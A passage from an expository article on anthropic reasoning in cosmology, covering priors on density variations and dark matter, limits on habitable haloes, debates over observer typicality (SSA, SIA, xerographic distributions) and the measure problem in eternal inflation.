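where C is a number of order 1. For n = 4 and C = 1, a Q of 10⁻⁶ is about 10^3,400 times as probable as one of 10⁻⁵. No power of Q can offset this, so the large-Q catastrophe gives way to a small-Q one. Other potentials have the same problem, because the amount of expansion generally depends exponentially on their parameters. (These priors measure the volume of space at the end of inflation in one particular way. A later section compares such rules.)

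The catastrophe does not arise if a different field produced the density variations. In curvaton models, a second field χ has too little energy to affect inflation, but its fluctuations later pass to ordinary matter and radiation. Q is then proportional to 1/χ, so a flat prior on χ gives a prior on Q proportional to 1/Q². Multiplying by Q³ gives a distribution proportional to Q, and the chance of a value no larger than ours is about 1%. Garriga and Vilenkin found this "somewhat uncomfortable, but perhaps not unreasonably small". With three such fields, every tenfold range of Q is equally likely and our value is unremarkable.

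They also suggested that the upper limit on Q could be closer to our value than 10⁻⁴ is. Passing stars send comets towards the inner planets, and nearby supernovae are dangerous too. Intelligent life took about 100 million years to evolve after the last major extinction, about the same as the typical interval between extinctions. If major extinctions were much more frequent, observers might not have time to evolve.

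Observation is therefore strong evidence against some combinations of an inflation model and a prior, but not against the general idea that Q varies. Sandora still considers the Q catastrophe an open problem and suggests using it to judge which theories of the early universe are worth pursuing.

### Limits on the density of haloes

In *Dimensionless constants, cosmology and other dark matters* (2005), Tegmark, Aguirre and colleagues added a third variable, the mass of matter per photon, ξ. This ratio stays constant as the universe expands. In our universe it is about 4 eV, a few billionths of a proton's mass. Vacuum energy, Q and ξ have no direct effect on chemistry, so the team could ignore biochemistry and count stable solar systems.

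The first haloes form with a typical density proportional to Q³ξ⁴. Density variations start to grow when matter becomes denser than radiation, which happens at a density proportional to ξ⁴. Before haloes collapse, expansion lowers the matter density to a fraction of that value proportional to Q³. Haloes can form only if the vacuum energy density is not far above their typical density. They must also be dense enough for their gas to cool and form stars, but not so dense that passing stars disrupt planets.

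For the last requirement, Tegmark and colleagues treated an encounter as dangerous if another star came closer than the Earth is to the Sun, and they allowed at most one such encounter per billion years. Comets could make the limit stricter, but frequent encounters might strip away the clouds of comets around stars, so the danger may not keep rising with density.

The table lists the main limits for a fixed amount of ordinary matter per photon. Here x is ξ divided by its observed value, and the first limit assumes the observed vacuum energy.

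| Requirement | Limit |
|---|---|
| Haloes form before the vacuum energy stops them | Q above 10⁻⁵ x^(−4/3) |
| Gas in haloes cools quickly enough | Q above 10⁻⁶ x^(−2/3) |
| Passing stars leave planets undisturbed | Q below 10⁻⁴/x |
| Black holes do not take over the early universe | Q below 0.1 |
| Galaxy-sized variations survive until atoms form | x above about 1/3 |
| Discs of gas can break up into stars | x below about 20 |

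A flat prior for the vacuum energy favours the largest permitted halo density, because denser haloes can form with more vacuum energy. If ξ is fixed, Q rises to the limit set by passing stars, about 10⁻⁴. If ξ can also vary, the density can increase further along that limit, where Q falls as 1/x and Q³ξ⁴ therefore rises in proportion to x, until x reaches 20. Q is then about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so letting ξ vary moves the predicted Q from above the 2 × 10⁻⁵ that Tegmark and colleagues give for our universe to below it.

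The density limit also breaks Garriga and Vilenkin's factorisation. Every halo forms with at least about 16 times the density of the vacuum energy. If observers need haloes below some maximum density, the vacuum energy density they measure cannot exceed about a sixteenth of that maximum, however large Q is. The largest possible y therefore falls as 1/Q³, so the distribution of y again depends on the prior for Q.

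Tegmark and colleagues accordingly treat two predictions of the vacuum energy differently. The first takes the measured values of Q and ξ as given, and they call it "an unequivocal success". The second lets all three constants vary, so it depends on the maximum density of habitable haloes instead of on our Q and ξ. They regard it as uncertain because nobody knows that density well. Their praise for the first was premature, however, since the star-formation calculations in the previous section also fixed Q and ξ, and the least favourable gave our value a chance of only 0.5%.

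### Axions, a prior that follows from a random angle

Nobody can derive a reliable prior for Q, but physicists can derive one for ξ if dark matter is made of axions. The theory of the strong nuclear force contains an angle that could lie anywhere between 0 and 2π, yet measurements show that it is smaller than about 10⁻⁹. Our existence doesn't explain this, because much larger angles would apparently do life no harm. Roberto Peccei and Helen Quinn proposed a mechanism that makes the angle a changeable field, whose particles are axions. The field's energy is lowest when the angle is almost zero.

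In the early universe the field starts at some angle θ₀. It later rolls towards zero and oscillates around it, and these oscillations behave like cold dark matter. The amount of dark matter per photon is

ξ = ξ_max sin²(θ₀/2).

(In our universe dark matter outweighs ordinary matter by about five to one, so Tegmark and colleagues use ξ for either dark matter or all matter.) If the field acquired its angle early enough, inflation stretched a tiny patch with a single θ₀ across everything we can see. Regions far away have other angles. No angle is more likely than another, so θ₀ is uniformly distributed between 0 and π, and the chance of getting less dark matter than ξ is

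P(less than ξ) = (2/π) arcsin √(ξ/ξ_max).

When ξ is much smaller than ξ_max, this chance is proportional to √ξ. Its slope is the prior density, so

P_prior(ξ) ∝ ξ^(−1/2).

The unknown ξ_max only scales the prior, so it cancels in the formula for observers. The axion field also has too little energy to affect how much space inflates, so this prior avoids the problem with the priors for Q. It still favours a lot of dark matter, because the chance of a value below ξ doubles whenever ξ quadruples.

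With Q fixed and no limit on density, selection makes this tendency much stronger. Each tenfold increase in ξ multiplies the probability by about 30,000, so we should expect far more dark matter than we observe. Tegmark and colleagues then assumed that observers need haloes with less than 5,000 times today's average matter density. With this limit, the distribution peaks not far from the observed value, which lies inside the 95% range. But the agreement depends on the limit. If it applies only to the density of ordinary matter, the probability keeps rising with ξ until other effects intervene, such as gas failing to cool. Tegmark and colleagues expected a fuller calculation to restore the agreement but did not carry one out.

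Other kinds of dark matter have different priors. Sandora assumes a flat prior for particles left over from a hot early universe and one proportional to 1/ξ for black holes that formed soon after the big bang. Learning what dark matter consists of would therefore help settle which prior to use.

String theory suggests that there may be tens or hundreds of kinds of axion. Baryakhtar, Cyncynates and Henry examine what this does to the prediction in *Axiverse Lampposts* (2026). They assume that observers exist only where the ratio of dark to ordinary matter, ζ, is between 2.5 and 100. Within this range they make the number of observers proportional to 1/(1 + ζ), using a counting rule that a later section explains. If every axion can easily produce too much dark matter, the distribution for N axions is

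P_obs(ζ) ∝ ζ^((N−2)/2)/(1 + ζ).

For one axion, the numerator is ζ^(−1/2), the same prior as before. Each axion's contribution is proportional to the square of its angle, so the total is like a squared distance from the origin in a space with N dimensions. A universe has little dark matter only if all N angles are small, and little of the space's volume lies near the origin. The chance of having no more dark matter than we do is 30% for one axion, 16% for two, 6% for three and 2% for four, and it continues to fall exponentially as the number of axions grows.

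Two effects slow this fall. If inflation lasts long enough at a low enough energy, heavier axions settle close to their lowest energy before it ends. They then contribute little dark matter and no longer count against the prediction. The starting angle in this case follows

p(θ₀) ∝ exp(−8π²V(θ₀)/3H⁴),

where V is the axion's energy density and H is the rate of expansion during inflation. The uniform distribution that Tegmark and colleagues used is the limit of large H. Interactions between axions also help by reducing the range over which each field can move, typically by a factor of √N.

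Baryakhtar and colleagues simulated sets of 200 axions under three combinations of assumptions and found chances of 25%, 35% and 99% that the result would be compatible with our dark matter. But they chose the expansion rates to get reasonable chances, so the simulations show that a universe with many axions can be compatible with our dark matter, but not how often it would be. If inflation was short, the angles also depend on whatever came before it, and the derivation of the prior no longer holds.

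### Habitable universes unlike ours

All these limits apply to universes fairly similar to ours. Anthony Aguirre described a very different kind in *The Cold Big-Bang Cosmology as a Counter-example to Several Anthropic Arguments* (2001). Our universe contains more than a billion photons for each proton or neutron, and this hot radiation governed its early history. A cold big bang starts with far fewer. Aguirre showed that some or all of the main cosmological constants, including the vacuum energy and Q, can then differ from ours by orders of magnitude and Sun-like stars with planets will still form.

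An even larger change is possible in particle physics. *A Universe Without Weak Interactions* (2006), by Roni Harnik, Graham Kribs and Gilad Perez, describes a universe without the weak nuclear force, which makes free neutrons decay in ours. The strength of this force is proportional to 1/v², where v is an energy that also sets the masses of quarks and electrons. Tegmark and colleagues note that raising v about fivefold, with everything else fixed, would leave no atoms except hydrogen, because neutrons would decay even inside nuclei. But each particle's mass is v multiplied by a separate constant. If those constants fall in proportion as v rises, the masses stay the same while the strength of the weak force approaches zero.

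Researchers disagree about whether life could exist in a universe without the weak force. *Problems in a weakless universe* (2006) argues that such a universe would probably make too little oxygen. *Universes without the Weak Force* (2018) revisits the question by studying how stars and the early universe behave when neutrons are stable.

Both examples show that a narrow range may not be the complete anthropic range. Changing one constant at a time explores only straight lines through our own universe's values, and can miss habitable combinations elsewhere. *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* goes further and argues that no version of the anthropic principle can explain why we do not live in a cold big bang universe, since those universes also have plenty of galaxies and stars. The argument holds if the principle requires only that stars and planets exist. A theory with a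 prior could still explain why we do not live in a cold universe, if it made such universes rare or gave them few observers, but nobody has such a theory.

Distant habitable universes do not invalidate a conditional prediction. The joint probability of two constants is the product of two parts,

P(Λ, Q) = P(Q) × P(Λ given Q).

The second part concerns only observers who share our Q, so universes with a very different Q cannot change it. The same is true for any other constant whose measured value we take as given. If our vacuum energy had turned out to be a million times smaller than such observers should expect, that would have been strong evidence against a theory with a flat prior, whatever other universes exist. The conditional prediction is a valid consistency check, but a theory must also get P(Q) right. With Q fixed, our vacuum energy has the same 5–10% chance in the simplest curvaton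 model as in the models with a flat prior for λ, but the chance of a Q as small as ours is about 1% in the curvaton model and 0.001% in the flat-prior models.

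## Why we should count as typical observers

The anthropic formula gives the share of all observers who measure each value of a constant. To use that share as the probability of our own measurement, a physicist has to treat us as typical, as if we were a random draw from all those observers. No such draw took place, and physicists and philosophers disagree about what could justify the assumption and which observers it should cover.

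### When the number of observers matters

Suppose a constant has three possible values, A, B and C, with equal prior probabilities. A universe contains 90 observers if the value is A, 10 if it is B and none if it is C. Our existence rules out C, but it does not imply that A is nine times as likely as B.

If all three kinds of universe exist, there are 100 observers, and 90 of them measure A. An observer who knows nothing else about herself and reasons as if she were a random member of the 100 will give A a probability of 90%. If there is only one universe, of unknown kind, this population of 100 does not exist. Observers were certain to appear whether the value was A or B, so their appearance leaves the two values at 50% each.

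Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, points out that the same distinction arises with animals. Suppose a forest contains a pack of either five or ten wolves, with equal probability, and a guide is certain to show you a wolf. You learn nothing about the size of the pack from seeing it. But if both packs live in the forest and you spot a wolf at random, it is twice as likely to come from the larger one.

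The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined two assumptions about such cases in *Anthropic Bias* (2002). The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers in your reference class. It concerns only observers who actually exist, so it gives no reason to prefer A when there is a single universe. The self-indication assumption (SIA) is that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, trace the SIA to the philosopher Dennis Dieks.

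| Situation | Assumption | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One universe of unknown kind | SSA | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| One universe of unknown kind | SIA | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| All three kinds exist | SSA or SIA | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Weighting by the number of observers therefore requires either SIA or a real ensemble in which we are typical. Weinberg and his colleagues assumed that regions with different vacuum energies really exist, so SSA is enough for their calculation. Someone who believes in only one universe, and regards the other values as merely possible, needs SIA to use the same weights.

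Vilenkin's principle of mediocrity, which he proposed in 1995, belongs with SSA. In its original form, we should regard our civilisation as a random pick from all the civilisations in the multiverse. The anthropic weight is then the average number of civilisations in a universe. Vilenkin explains in *Quantum Cosmology and the Constants of Nature* that he chose a new name because people who invoked the anthropic principle usually just gave a probability of zero to values unsuitable for life. He also warns that the principle's predictions may be wrong. For a prediction at 95% confidence, *The Principle of Mediocrity* (2011) discards the most extreme 2.5% of observers at each end of the distribution, so one observer in twenty will find that the prediction fails even if the theory is correct.

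### What each assumption costs

The main difficulty for SSA is the choice of reference class. Weinstein (2005), in *Anthropic reasoning and typicality in multiverse cosmology and string theory*, imagines a "Googolverse" with 10¹⁰⁰ kinds of universe, of which 100,000 support observers. Nearly all of these observers are aliens. Humans can live in only 17 kinds of universe, and the constants we measure are typical of those 17 but very unusual among the 100,000. Our measurements therefore count against the theory if the reference class is all observers, but fit it well if the class is only humans.

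The choice matters even when everyone agrees on what an observer is. Garriga and Vilenkin describe a universe with equal numbers of large and small civilisations, whose inhabitants do not know which kind they live in. Suppose the large ones have a million members and the small ones a thousand. Each civilisation has one astronomer, who is about to make an observation that will reveal its size. Half of all astronomers live in large civilisations, so an astronomer should assign a 50% probability to living in one. An ordinary citizen should assign 99.9%, because nearly all citizens live in large civilisations.

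Garriga and Vilenkin see no contradiction, because the astronomer knows she is an astronomer and the citizen knows he is not. For a physical constant, counting civilisations and counting individuals give different answers only if the typical size of a civilisation depends on the constant and we do not know the size of our own. This removes one ambiguity but does not settle whether Weinstein's Aliens belong in the class.

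SIA faces an objection that Bostrom called the presumptuous philosopher. In Burock's short version, scientists are debating two theories that the evidence supports equally. One predicts a trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion. A philosopher interrupts to say that the second theory is a trillion times more likely, so no experiment is needed. Most people find this absurd, although it follows directly from SIA.

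The objection also affects the choice of prior for the vacuum energy. Imagine two theories that predict the same finite number of regions, with vacuum energies of up to 10⁸ GeV⁴. The first theory's prior is flat in the vacuum energy, which puts about 3 × 10⁻⁵² of the regions in the anthropic range. The second's is flat in the energy scale E, which puts about 10⁻¹³ of them there. If all habitable regions have the same population, the second theory has around 4 × 10³⁸ times as many observers. SIA would make the second theory practically certain before anyone had examined the physics behind either prior, whereas SSA would keep the two theories equally probable until someone measured the vacuum energy.

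The statistician Radford Neal proposed in 2006 to do without either assumption. On his approach, you condition on everything you know, including all your memories, but treat the evidence as the fact that *someone* with exactly those memories exists. If each observer has a tiny chance ε of having them, the chance that at least one of N observers does is

1 − (1 − ε)^N,

which is close to Nε when Nε is small. In the single-universe example, this comes to 90ε for value A and 10ε for value B. The result is 90/10, the same as with SIA, although no one has assumed that existence itself favours larger populations.

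The agreement no longer holds in a very large universe. Once N is much greater than 1/ε, someone with your memories almost certainly exists whatever the constant's value, so adding observers makes no further difference. Garriga and Vilenkin point out that Neal assumed a universe small enough for a person's information to identify that person uniquely. The multiverses that cosmologists use to explain constants are too large for that.

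### Humans and Jovians

In *Are We Typical?*, Hartle and Srednicki (2007) reject the presumption that we are typical. They imagine two theories, one on which intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and one on which none do. Because Jupiter is so much larger than Earth, the first theory predicts far more Jovians than humans. They argue that it would be absurd to dismiss this theory, without evidence about Jupiter, because it would make humans unusual.

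They locate the mistake in the likelihood, which is the probability that a theory gives to the data. We know the number of humans H, but we have no data on the number of Jovians J. The likelihood is therefore the sum over every possible number of Jovians,

P(data | T) = Σ_J P(H, J | T).

Someone who assumes that she could have been any intelligent being in the solar system inserts an extra factor:

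P(data | T) = Σ_J [H/(H + J)] P(H, J | T).

If the first theory predicts a thousand Jovians for every human, this factor reduces its likelihood about a thousandfold. Hartle and Srednicki accept the factor only if somebody has actually drawn one being at random from the whole solar system and found a human. Noticing that one is human is not such a draw. If it were, Hartle and Srednicki could both notice that they are human and square the factor, even though the two results are obviously not independent. They call the mistake of treating this observation as a random draw the "selection fallacy".

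Their alternative treats our evidence as the fact that our data occur at least once. They illustrate it with a universe that passes through N cycles, each either red or blue, with a probability p that observers exist in any given cycle. We observe red. If a theory predicts N_R red cycles, its likelihood is

1 − (1 − p)^(N_R),

which has the same form as the expression for Neal's approach. Take 1,000 cycles, and compare a theory on which all are red with one on which only ten are. If p is 50%, both likelihoods are at least 99.9%, so seeing red hardly distinguishes the theories. If p is one in a million, the likelihoods are about 0.1% and 0.001%, and seeing red favours the all-red theory by a hundred to one. Our colour is informative only when observers are so rare that there may well be no others.

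Hartle and Srednicki allow physicists to prefer theories that make us typical, but want them to state this preference openly as part of the prior, so that others can see it does not come from data.

On their view, the measured vacuum energy cannot favour one theory of a large enough multiverse over another. In such a multiverse, observers somewhere measure each value in the anthropic range, so every such theory gives our data a likelihood of practically one.

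### The replies

In *Typicality Defended*, Page (2007) objects that Hartle and Srednicki discard part of the evidence. We know that *we* observe certain data, not just that the data exist somewhere. Suppose a theory predicts one region where observers see D₁ and 999 regions where they see D₂. Both D₁ and D₂ certainly exist, so their probabilities of existing add up to two. But a single observer sees only one of them, so Page requires the probabilities of all possible observations to add up to one. It is then natural to assign probabilities of 0.001 to D₁ and 0.999 to D₂.

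Page argues that without this requirement, the best theory would be that everything possible exists, because that theory is simple and guarantees that all possible data will occur. He also thinks the lack of a physical selection doesn't matter. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome happens in some branch and nothing selects a branch, but physicists still calculate as if something did.

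The two sides disagree less about the Jovians than this suggests. Page agrees that a theory can make us atypical and still be true, since a high prior can outweigh a low likelihood. He compares this with solipsism, which gives one's own experiences a high likelihood but is too contrived to deserve a high prior.

The requirement that probabilities add up to one would also allow D₁ a probability of 0.5. Page gets 0.001 by giving all 1,000 regions equal weight, on the ground that nothing relevant distinguishes their observers apart from the data. This is a reasonable assumption, but it is the same as assuming typicality.

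Another argument comes from laboratory science. Suppose a theory gives some experimental result a chance of one in a million, and your laboratory obtains it. You would normally reject the theory. But if ten million laboratories across the universe run the same experiment, at least one will almost certainly get this result even if the theory is true. On Hartle and Srednicki's account, you would have to know how many laboratories there are before drawing any conclusion. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007), in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, conclude that Hartle and Srednicki's prescription would put an end to experimental science. Even building a second laboratory would be unwise, because it would make the first one's results less conclusive. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang admit that there is no direct evidence for typicality and defend it by its record of success.

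Garriga and Vilenkin offer a more practical defence. In their view, the ideal reference class consists of all the observers who have exactly the same information as you, so none of them can tell which one they are. When they perform an experiment, the class splits according to the results, and the probability of each result is the fraction of observers who obtain it. Nobody can calculate in that much detail, so physicists use wider classes, such as all human-like observers who have measured the same constants except one. Some members of a wide class will be misled because of unusual features that nobody took into account. But if all of them bet on the distribution for the class, more will win than lose. Garriga and Vilenkin therefore recommend assuming that we are typical of any class we belong to until there is evidence against it.

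To explain a constant that has already been measured, they widen the class again to include observers who found other values. (A later section considers whether choosing a class in the light of the data makes the argument circular.)

Their answer to the Jovian example relies on SIA. Suppose the Jovian theory implies that there are 999 Jovians for every human. Under SIA, an observer who knows only that he exists somewhere in the solar system should multiply the odds of that theory by 1,000. He then sees that he is on Earth, which had a probability of 1/1,000 under the Jovian theory and was certain under the other theory. The two factors cancel, so he has learned nothing about life on Jupiter.

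This cancellation occurs whatever reference class we choose. SIA multiplies a theory's probability by the number of observers in the class, and SSA then multiplies it by the fraction of them who share our evidence. The product is the number of observers who share our evidence. So when we compare theories, SIA removes both the reference-class problem and the penalty for predicting Jovians. But the presumptuous philosopher problem remains, because a larger universe can contain more people with exactly our evidence. Garriga and Vilenkin call SIA "somewhat controversial" and adopt it only for the sake of this argument.

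### Typicality as an explicit hypothesis

Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, moved towards their critics by accepting that every analysis of a laboratory experiment tacitly assumes some kind of typicality. They still refused to treat it as a law. If a theory T predicts N copies of all our data, at different places, it says what will happen to each copy but not which copy is us. Even a complete, deterministic theory would leave this out. They fill the gap with a xerographic distribution ξ (the name comes from photocopying), which gives the probability ξᵢ that we are copy i. The chance that we will next observe a result q is

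P(q) = Σᵢ ξᵢ P(q at copy i).

To assume we are typical is to set every ξᵢ to 1/N. The distribution can also cover wider classes, such as all observers, whatever they see. In the coloured-cycles example, if we are typical of all observers, the theory with ten red cycles out of 1,000 has a likelihood of 1% and the all-red theory has one of 100%. If we are typical only of observers who see red, the formula is the same as in 2007. The earlier dispute becomes a choice between these two distributions. Experiments test the pair (T, ξ), which Srednicki and Hartle call a framework.

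In *The Xerographic Distribution* (2010), Srednicki and Hartle apply this to Boltzmann brains, which are observers that form by chance when particles fluctuate into the right arrangement, complete with false memories. Suppose a theory predicts one ordinary observer with our data and a vast number of Boltzmann brains with the same data. Srednicki and Hartle compare two choices of ξ. If ξ is uniform, we are almost certainly Boltzmann brains, and our next few seconds should bear no relation to our past. The framework fails when those seconds pass normally. If ξ is zero for every Boltzmann brain, the same theory predicts an orderly future and passes the test. They justify the second choice by noting that if we were Boltzmann brains, we would have no reason to trust the evidence that led us to the theory. Others would discard the theory and keep the uniform distribution. The test cannot decide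 between these responses, because a theory without Boltzmann brains also predicts an orderly future.

The freedom to choose ξ makes failed predictions harder to interpret. In the calculation by Sorini and colleagues, only 0.5% of observers measure a vacuum energy as small as ours. A defender of that multiverse could save it by giving extra weight to observers who measure small values. *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* raises a similar worry that a false prediction may show only that we are not typical, unless mediocrity is more secure than the rest of the argument. Srednicki and Hartle reply that every framework also needs a prior probability, and that scientists should favour frameworks that go on to predict new data. Predicting new data is a demanding test for Boltzmann brains, because new data arrive every second, but a much weaker one for a constant we have already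 measured, since repeating the measurement will give the same value whichever ξ is right.

Azhar (2015), in *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology*, generalised the coloured cycles to regions with different chances of containing observers, and compared frameworks by the likelihood they give to our seeing red. For any fixed theory, the uniform distribution over all observers who see red gave the highest likelihood. When the theory could also vary, a framework without this distribution sometimes did better. For example, with three cycles, a theory with one red cycle and the uniform distribution has a likelihood of p. A theory in which the first two cycles are red, combined with the assumption that we are typical of all observers in those two cycles, has a likelihood of p(2 − p). If p is 50%, the likelihoods are 50% and 75%.

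This is weaker evidence against typicality than it may seem, because the second theory has the same likelihood, p(2 − p), when combined with the uniform distribution. Its advantage comes entirely from having another red cycle. Azhar's first result implies that switching to the uniform distribution never lowers the likelihood. The comparison matters mainly when a theory cannot sensibly be combined with that distribution, as in Azhar's example, which is again a theory full of Boltzmann brains. Azhar's result in favour of typicality is also limited, because it concerns observers who already share our data. The anthropic calculation of the vacuum energy requires us to be typical of a class that includes people who measured something else.

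In *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016), Azhar gives an example in which an observation could fail to distinguish between frameworks. It concerns how many kinds of particle make up most of the dark matter. In simple models that take the total amount of dark matter as given, typical observers find several kinds in similar amounts, while some atypical observers find that a single kind dominates. In models that do not fix the total, typical observers find a single dominant kind, and atypical ones can find several kinds sharing the total. If astronomers discovered a single dominant kind, they could not tell whether we are typical observers in a model that does not fix the total or atypical observers in one that does. Azhar notes that the predictions depend on the distributions assumed, so a complete theory might remove some of this ambiguity. Otherwise the choice between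 frameworks would have to rest partly on the prior probabilities assigned to them.

### The vacuum energy without typicality

Weinstein argues that physicists can avoid assuming we are typical observers by reading Carter's weak anthropic principle more literally. Carter wrote that the conditions necessary for "our presence as observers" restrict what we can expect to observe. Most physicists use the principle as if this phrase meant the presence of observers in general. That gives them a large class of observers, so they must assume we are typical of it to get a prediction for ourselves. But the phrase may instead refer to *our* presence. In that case, Weinstein says, we should condition on the most detailed description of ourselves that we have, including any constants we have measured, and we don't need to assume typicality.

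The literal reading is safe, but it gives up the original aim. Under it, any theory that gives our universe a probability above zero predicts that we will observe what we do observe. Weinstein accepts this and asks why anyone would expect to reason inductively from a single data point. But a single measurement can be informative when theories give it very different probabilities, as when a laboratory result has only a one-in-a-million chance under one of them. The literal reading discards those differences along with the typicality assumption.

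Maor, Krauss and Starkman (2007), in *Anthropics and Myopics*, ask how much survives if we assume only that intelligent life exists. They call a vacuum energy small if its magnitude is less than 100 times the critical density, the total density of a flat universe like ours. That is about 140 times the observed value. Let u be the probability that intelligent life is like us, meaning that it needs roughly the same conditions. Let b be the probability of a small vacuum energy given life like ours, and g the probability given life of some other kind. Then

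P(small | life) = bu + g(1 − u).

Even if b is 1, the existence of life makes a small vacuum energy only 2% likely when u and g are both 1%. If either is 90%, the probability is at least 90%. Our existence therefore makes a small value probable only if most intelligent life resembles us, or if other kinds of life need a small vacuum energy too. Maor and colleagues say we have no idea whether either condition holds. They compare us to a scientist in an isolated mountain village in New Guinea a thousand years ago, who has never met an outsider and concludes that everyone in the world comes from her village.

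We may not be quite so ignorant of g, since Weinberg's limit applies to any creature that needs matter to gather under gravity, whatever its chemistry, although the limit could be well above 140 times our value. Setting b to 1, however, is generous. In the model of Sorini and colleagues, which counts stars like those around us, half of the observers with a positive vacuum energy measure more than 539 times our value. Maor and colleagues' argument is strongest against the claim that life *as such* requires a small vacuum energy. A physicist who restricts the reference class to observers like us avoids this argument, but her prediction then covers only those observers.

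Dàvila (2026), in *A critical analysis of cosmological typicality and the anthropic principle*, examines the step in Weinberg's argument where the number of observers enters. Even when the physics is complete, we do not know which observer we are, and philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty. One way to resolve it is to treat ourselves as a random pick from all observers, which gives

P(ρ | we observe) ∝ P(ρ) N(ρ),

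the usual product of prior and anthropic weight. Another is to use only the fact that our universe contains at least one observer:

P(ρ | we observe) ∝ P(ρ) P(N(ρ) ≥ 1).

In the example with 90, 10 and no observers, the first rule splits the probability 90/10 and the second splits it 50/50. Dàvila finds both rules coherent and argues that physics alone cannot choose between them, so Weinberg's prediction depends on accepting the first.

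Dàvila compares the choice to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. When she wakes, "halfers" say she should give heads a probability of 1/2. "Thirders" say 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads. The comparison fits a single universe of unknown kind, where there is one coin and only one outcome is real. It fits Weinberg's multiverse less well, because every region there exists, as if researchers had run the experiment many times with different people. About two-thirds of all the awakenings would then follow tails. For the same reason, the presumptuous philosopher objection, which Dàvila also mentions, doesn't undermine a prediction made within one multiverse, since it arises when someone uses SIA to choose between theories.

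Dàvila also suggests that if life is extremely rare, the number of observers could fall much faster than the number of galaxies as the vacuum energy rises. Rarity alone would not have this effect, because if each star has the same chance of producing observers, halving the number of stars halves the expected number of observers, however small that chance is. Extreme rarity would make the two rules agree, because the probability of at least one observer is then almost equal to the expected number.

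If life is common, the second rule makes our vacuum energy harder to explain. Nearly every universe with galaxies would then contain an observer, so with a flat prior all values up to Weinberg's bound would be about equally likely. The chance of a value as small as ours would be the 0.4% or less that the bound alone gives, whereas Weinberg obtained 5% to 12% by counting observers. The second rule also makes the answer depend on how much space counts as one universe, since a larger volume is more likely to contain at least one observer. In an infinite region, where anything possible happens somewhere, the probability of at least one observer is one for every value that permits observers.

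## Counting observers when their number is infinite

The anthropic formula divides the number of observers who measure one value by the number who measure any value. In the multiverse that many cosmologists have in mind, both numbers are infinite, so the division has no definite answer, which is known as the measure problem. A measure is a rule for comparing these infinite numbers, and changing the measure can alter the predicted vacuum energy as much as changing the prior or the proxy.

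### How inflation could go on for ever

In some models, the energy that drives inflation belongs to a long-lived vacuum that can decay only by quantum tunnelling, which creates a bubble of lower-energy vacuum. The bubble expands, but so does the space around it. If inflating space grows to eight times its volume in the time that bubbles take to convert a tenth of it, there is then about seven times as much inflating space as before. Any particular spot will probably end up in a bubble eventually, but the total inflating volume keeps growing and new bubbles never stop forming.

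In other models, a field rolls slowly down a gentle slope and inflation ends when it nears the bottom. Quantum fluctuations also make the field jump up or down at random, differently in distant regions. If the jumps are larger than the distance the field rolls in the same time, the field climbs in some regions, which keep inflating and soon make up most of the volume. *Predictability crisis in early universe cosmology* (Smeenk, 2013) describes both routes to this "eternal inflation". Wherever inflation stops, it leaves a pocket universe, which can be infinitely large inside even though it began as a finite region.

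If bubbles can form in any vacuum of the string landscape, every kind of region occurs infinitely often. Schellekens lists three "big IF's" behind this picture: that the process continues for ever, that it reaches all the vacua, and that our universe is one of them. Smeenk adds that the calculations extend known physics to conditions where it may not be reliable. But Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2008) argue in *Properties of the scale factor measure* that eternal inflation is hard to avoid. Our vacuum's positive energy is enough to cause it unless the vacuum decays within roughly ten billion years.

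### Why the order of counting matters

Half of all whole numbers seem to be even. In the usual order, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the share of even numbers does approach one half as the list gets longer. But the same numbers can be listed as

1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, …

with two odd numbers before each even one. Every whole number still appears exactly once, yet the share of even numbers now approaches one third. Neither order is mathematically wrong. The usual one seems natural because we learn to count that way, but pocket universes have no usual order.

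A common kind of measure orders observers by time. Physicists follow a finite patch of inflating space, count the observers who appear in it before some cutoff time, and then let the cutoff go to infinity. The ratio of the counts in that limit is the relative probability. De Simone and colleagues note that the result depends on how time is defined but not on the choice of starting patch. Because the volume grows exponentially, most pockets at any moment have only just formed, so most of the observers counted appear shortly before the cutoff.

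For example, suppose the number of pockets grows tenfold every billion years. Half are "fast" pockets, where observers appear after one billion years, and half are "slow" pockets, where equally many observers appear after two billion. If we count the observers who have appeared by some cutoff time, those in slow pockets come only from pockets at least two billion years old. Those in fast pockets also come from pockets between one and two billion years old, so there are ten times as many of them, however late the cutoff is. Pairing each fast pocket with a slow one would instead give equal numbers of observers.

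### Observers per baryon and cutoffs in time

The earlier calculations of the vacuum energy counted observers per unit of matter, or per baryon (a proton or neutron), with no cutoff in time. This makes the numbers finite if we ignore observers who form by chance in the far future. Bousso and colleagues object that if there are infinitely many baryons, it is unclear why a region should count for less when a smaller fraction of its baryons become part of observers. The rule also cannot cover a whole landscape, since some vacua may contain nothing that corresponds to a baryon.

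The simplest cutoff uses proper time, the time shown by clocks that move with the expanding space, but it fails badly. The fastest-expanding vacuum sets the growth rate for the whole multiverse, and in a string landscape this rate could be close to the limit set by quantum gravity. De Simone and colleagues compare us with observers who evolve a billion years sooner and measure the background radiation at 2.9 K instead of our 2.73 K. The earlier observers would have about exp(10⁶⁰) times as much space to evolve in. Unless evolving that quickly is improbable by an even larger factor, almost all observers should see a hotter, younger universe than ours. Physicists call this the youngness paradox.

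De Simone and colleagues measure time by the scale factor, or how much space has stretched. They follow imaginary dust particles that spread out with space, and count observers along each particle's path until the space around it has stretched by a chosen factor. With time measured this way, fast-expanding and slow-expanding regions grow at nearly the same rate. Observers who see a cosmic background temperature of 2.73 K have about 0.8 times as much space to evolve in as those who see 2.9 K at an earlier time, so the rule only mildly favours early observers.

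This cutoff also avoids the small-Q catastrophe, which arose because regions that inflate more got exponentially more weight. If a region stretches by an extra factor e^N in length, its volume grows by an extra factor e^(3N). But to finish before the cutoff, it has to start earlier, when such regions were rarer by almost exactly the same factor, so the two effects nearly cancel.

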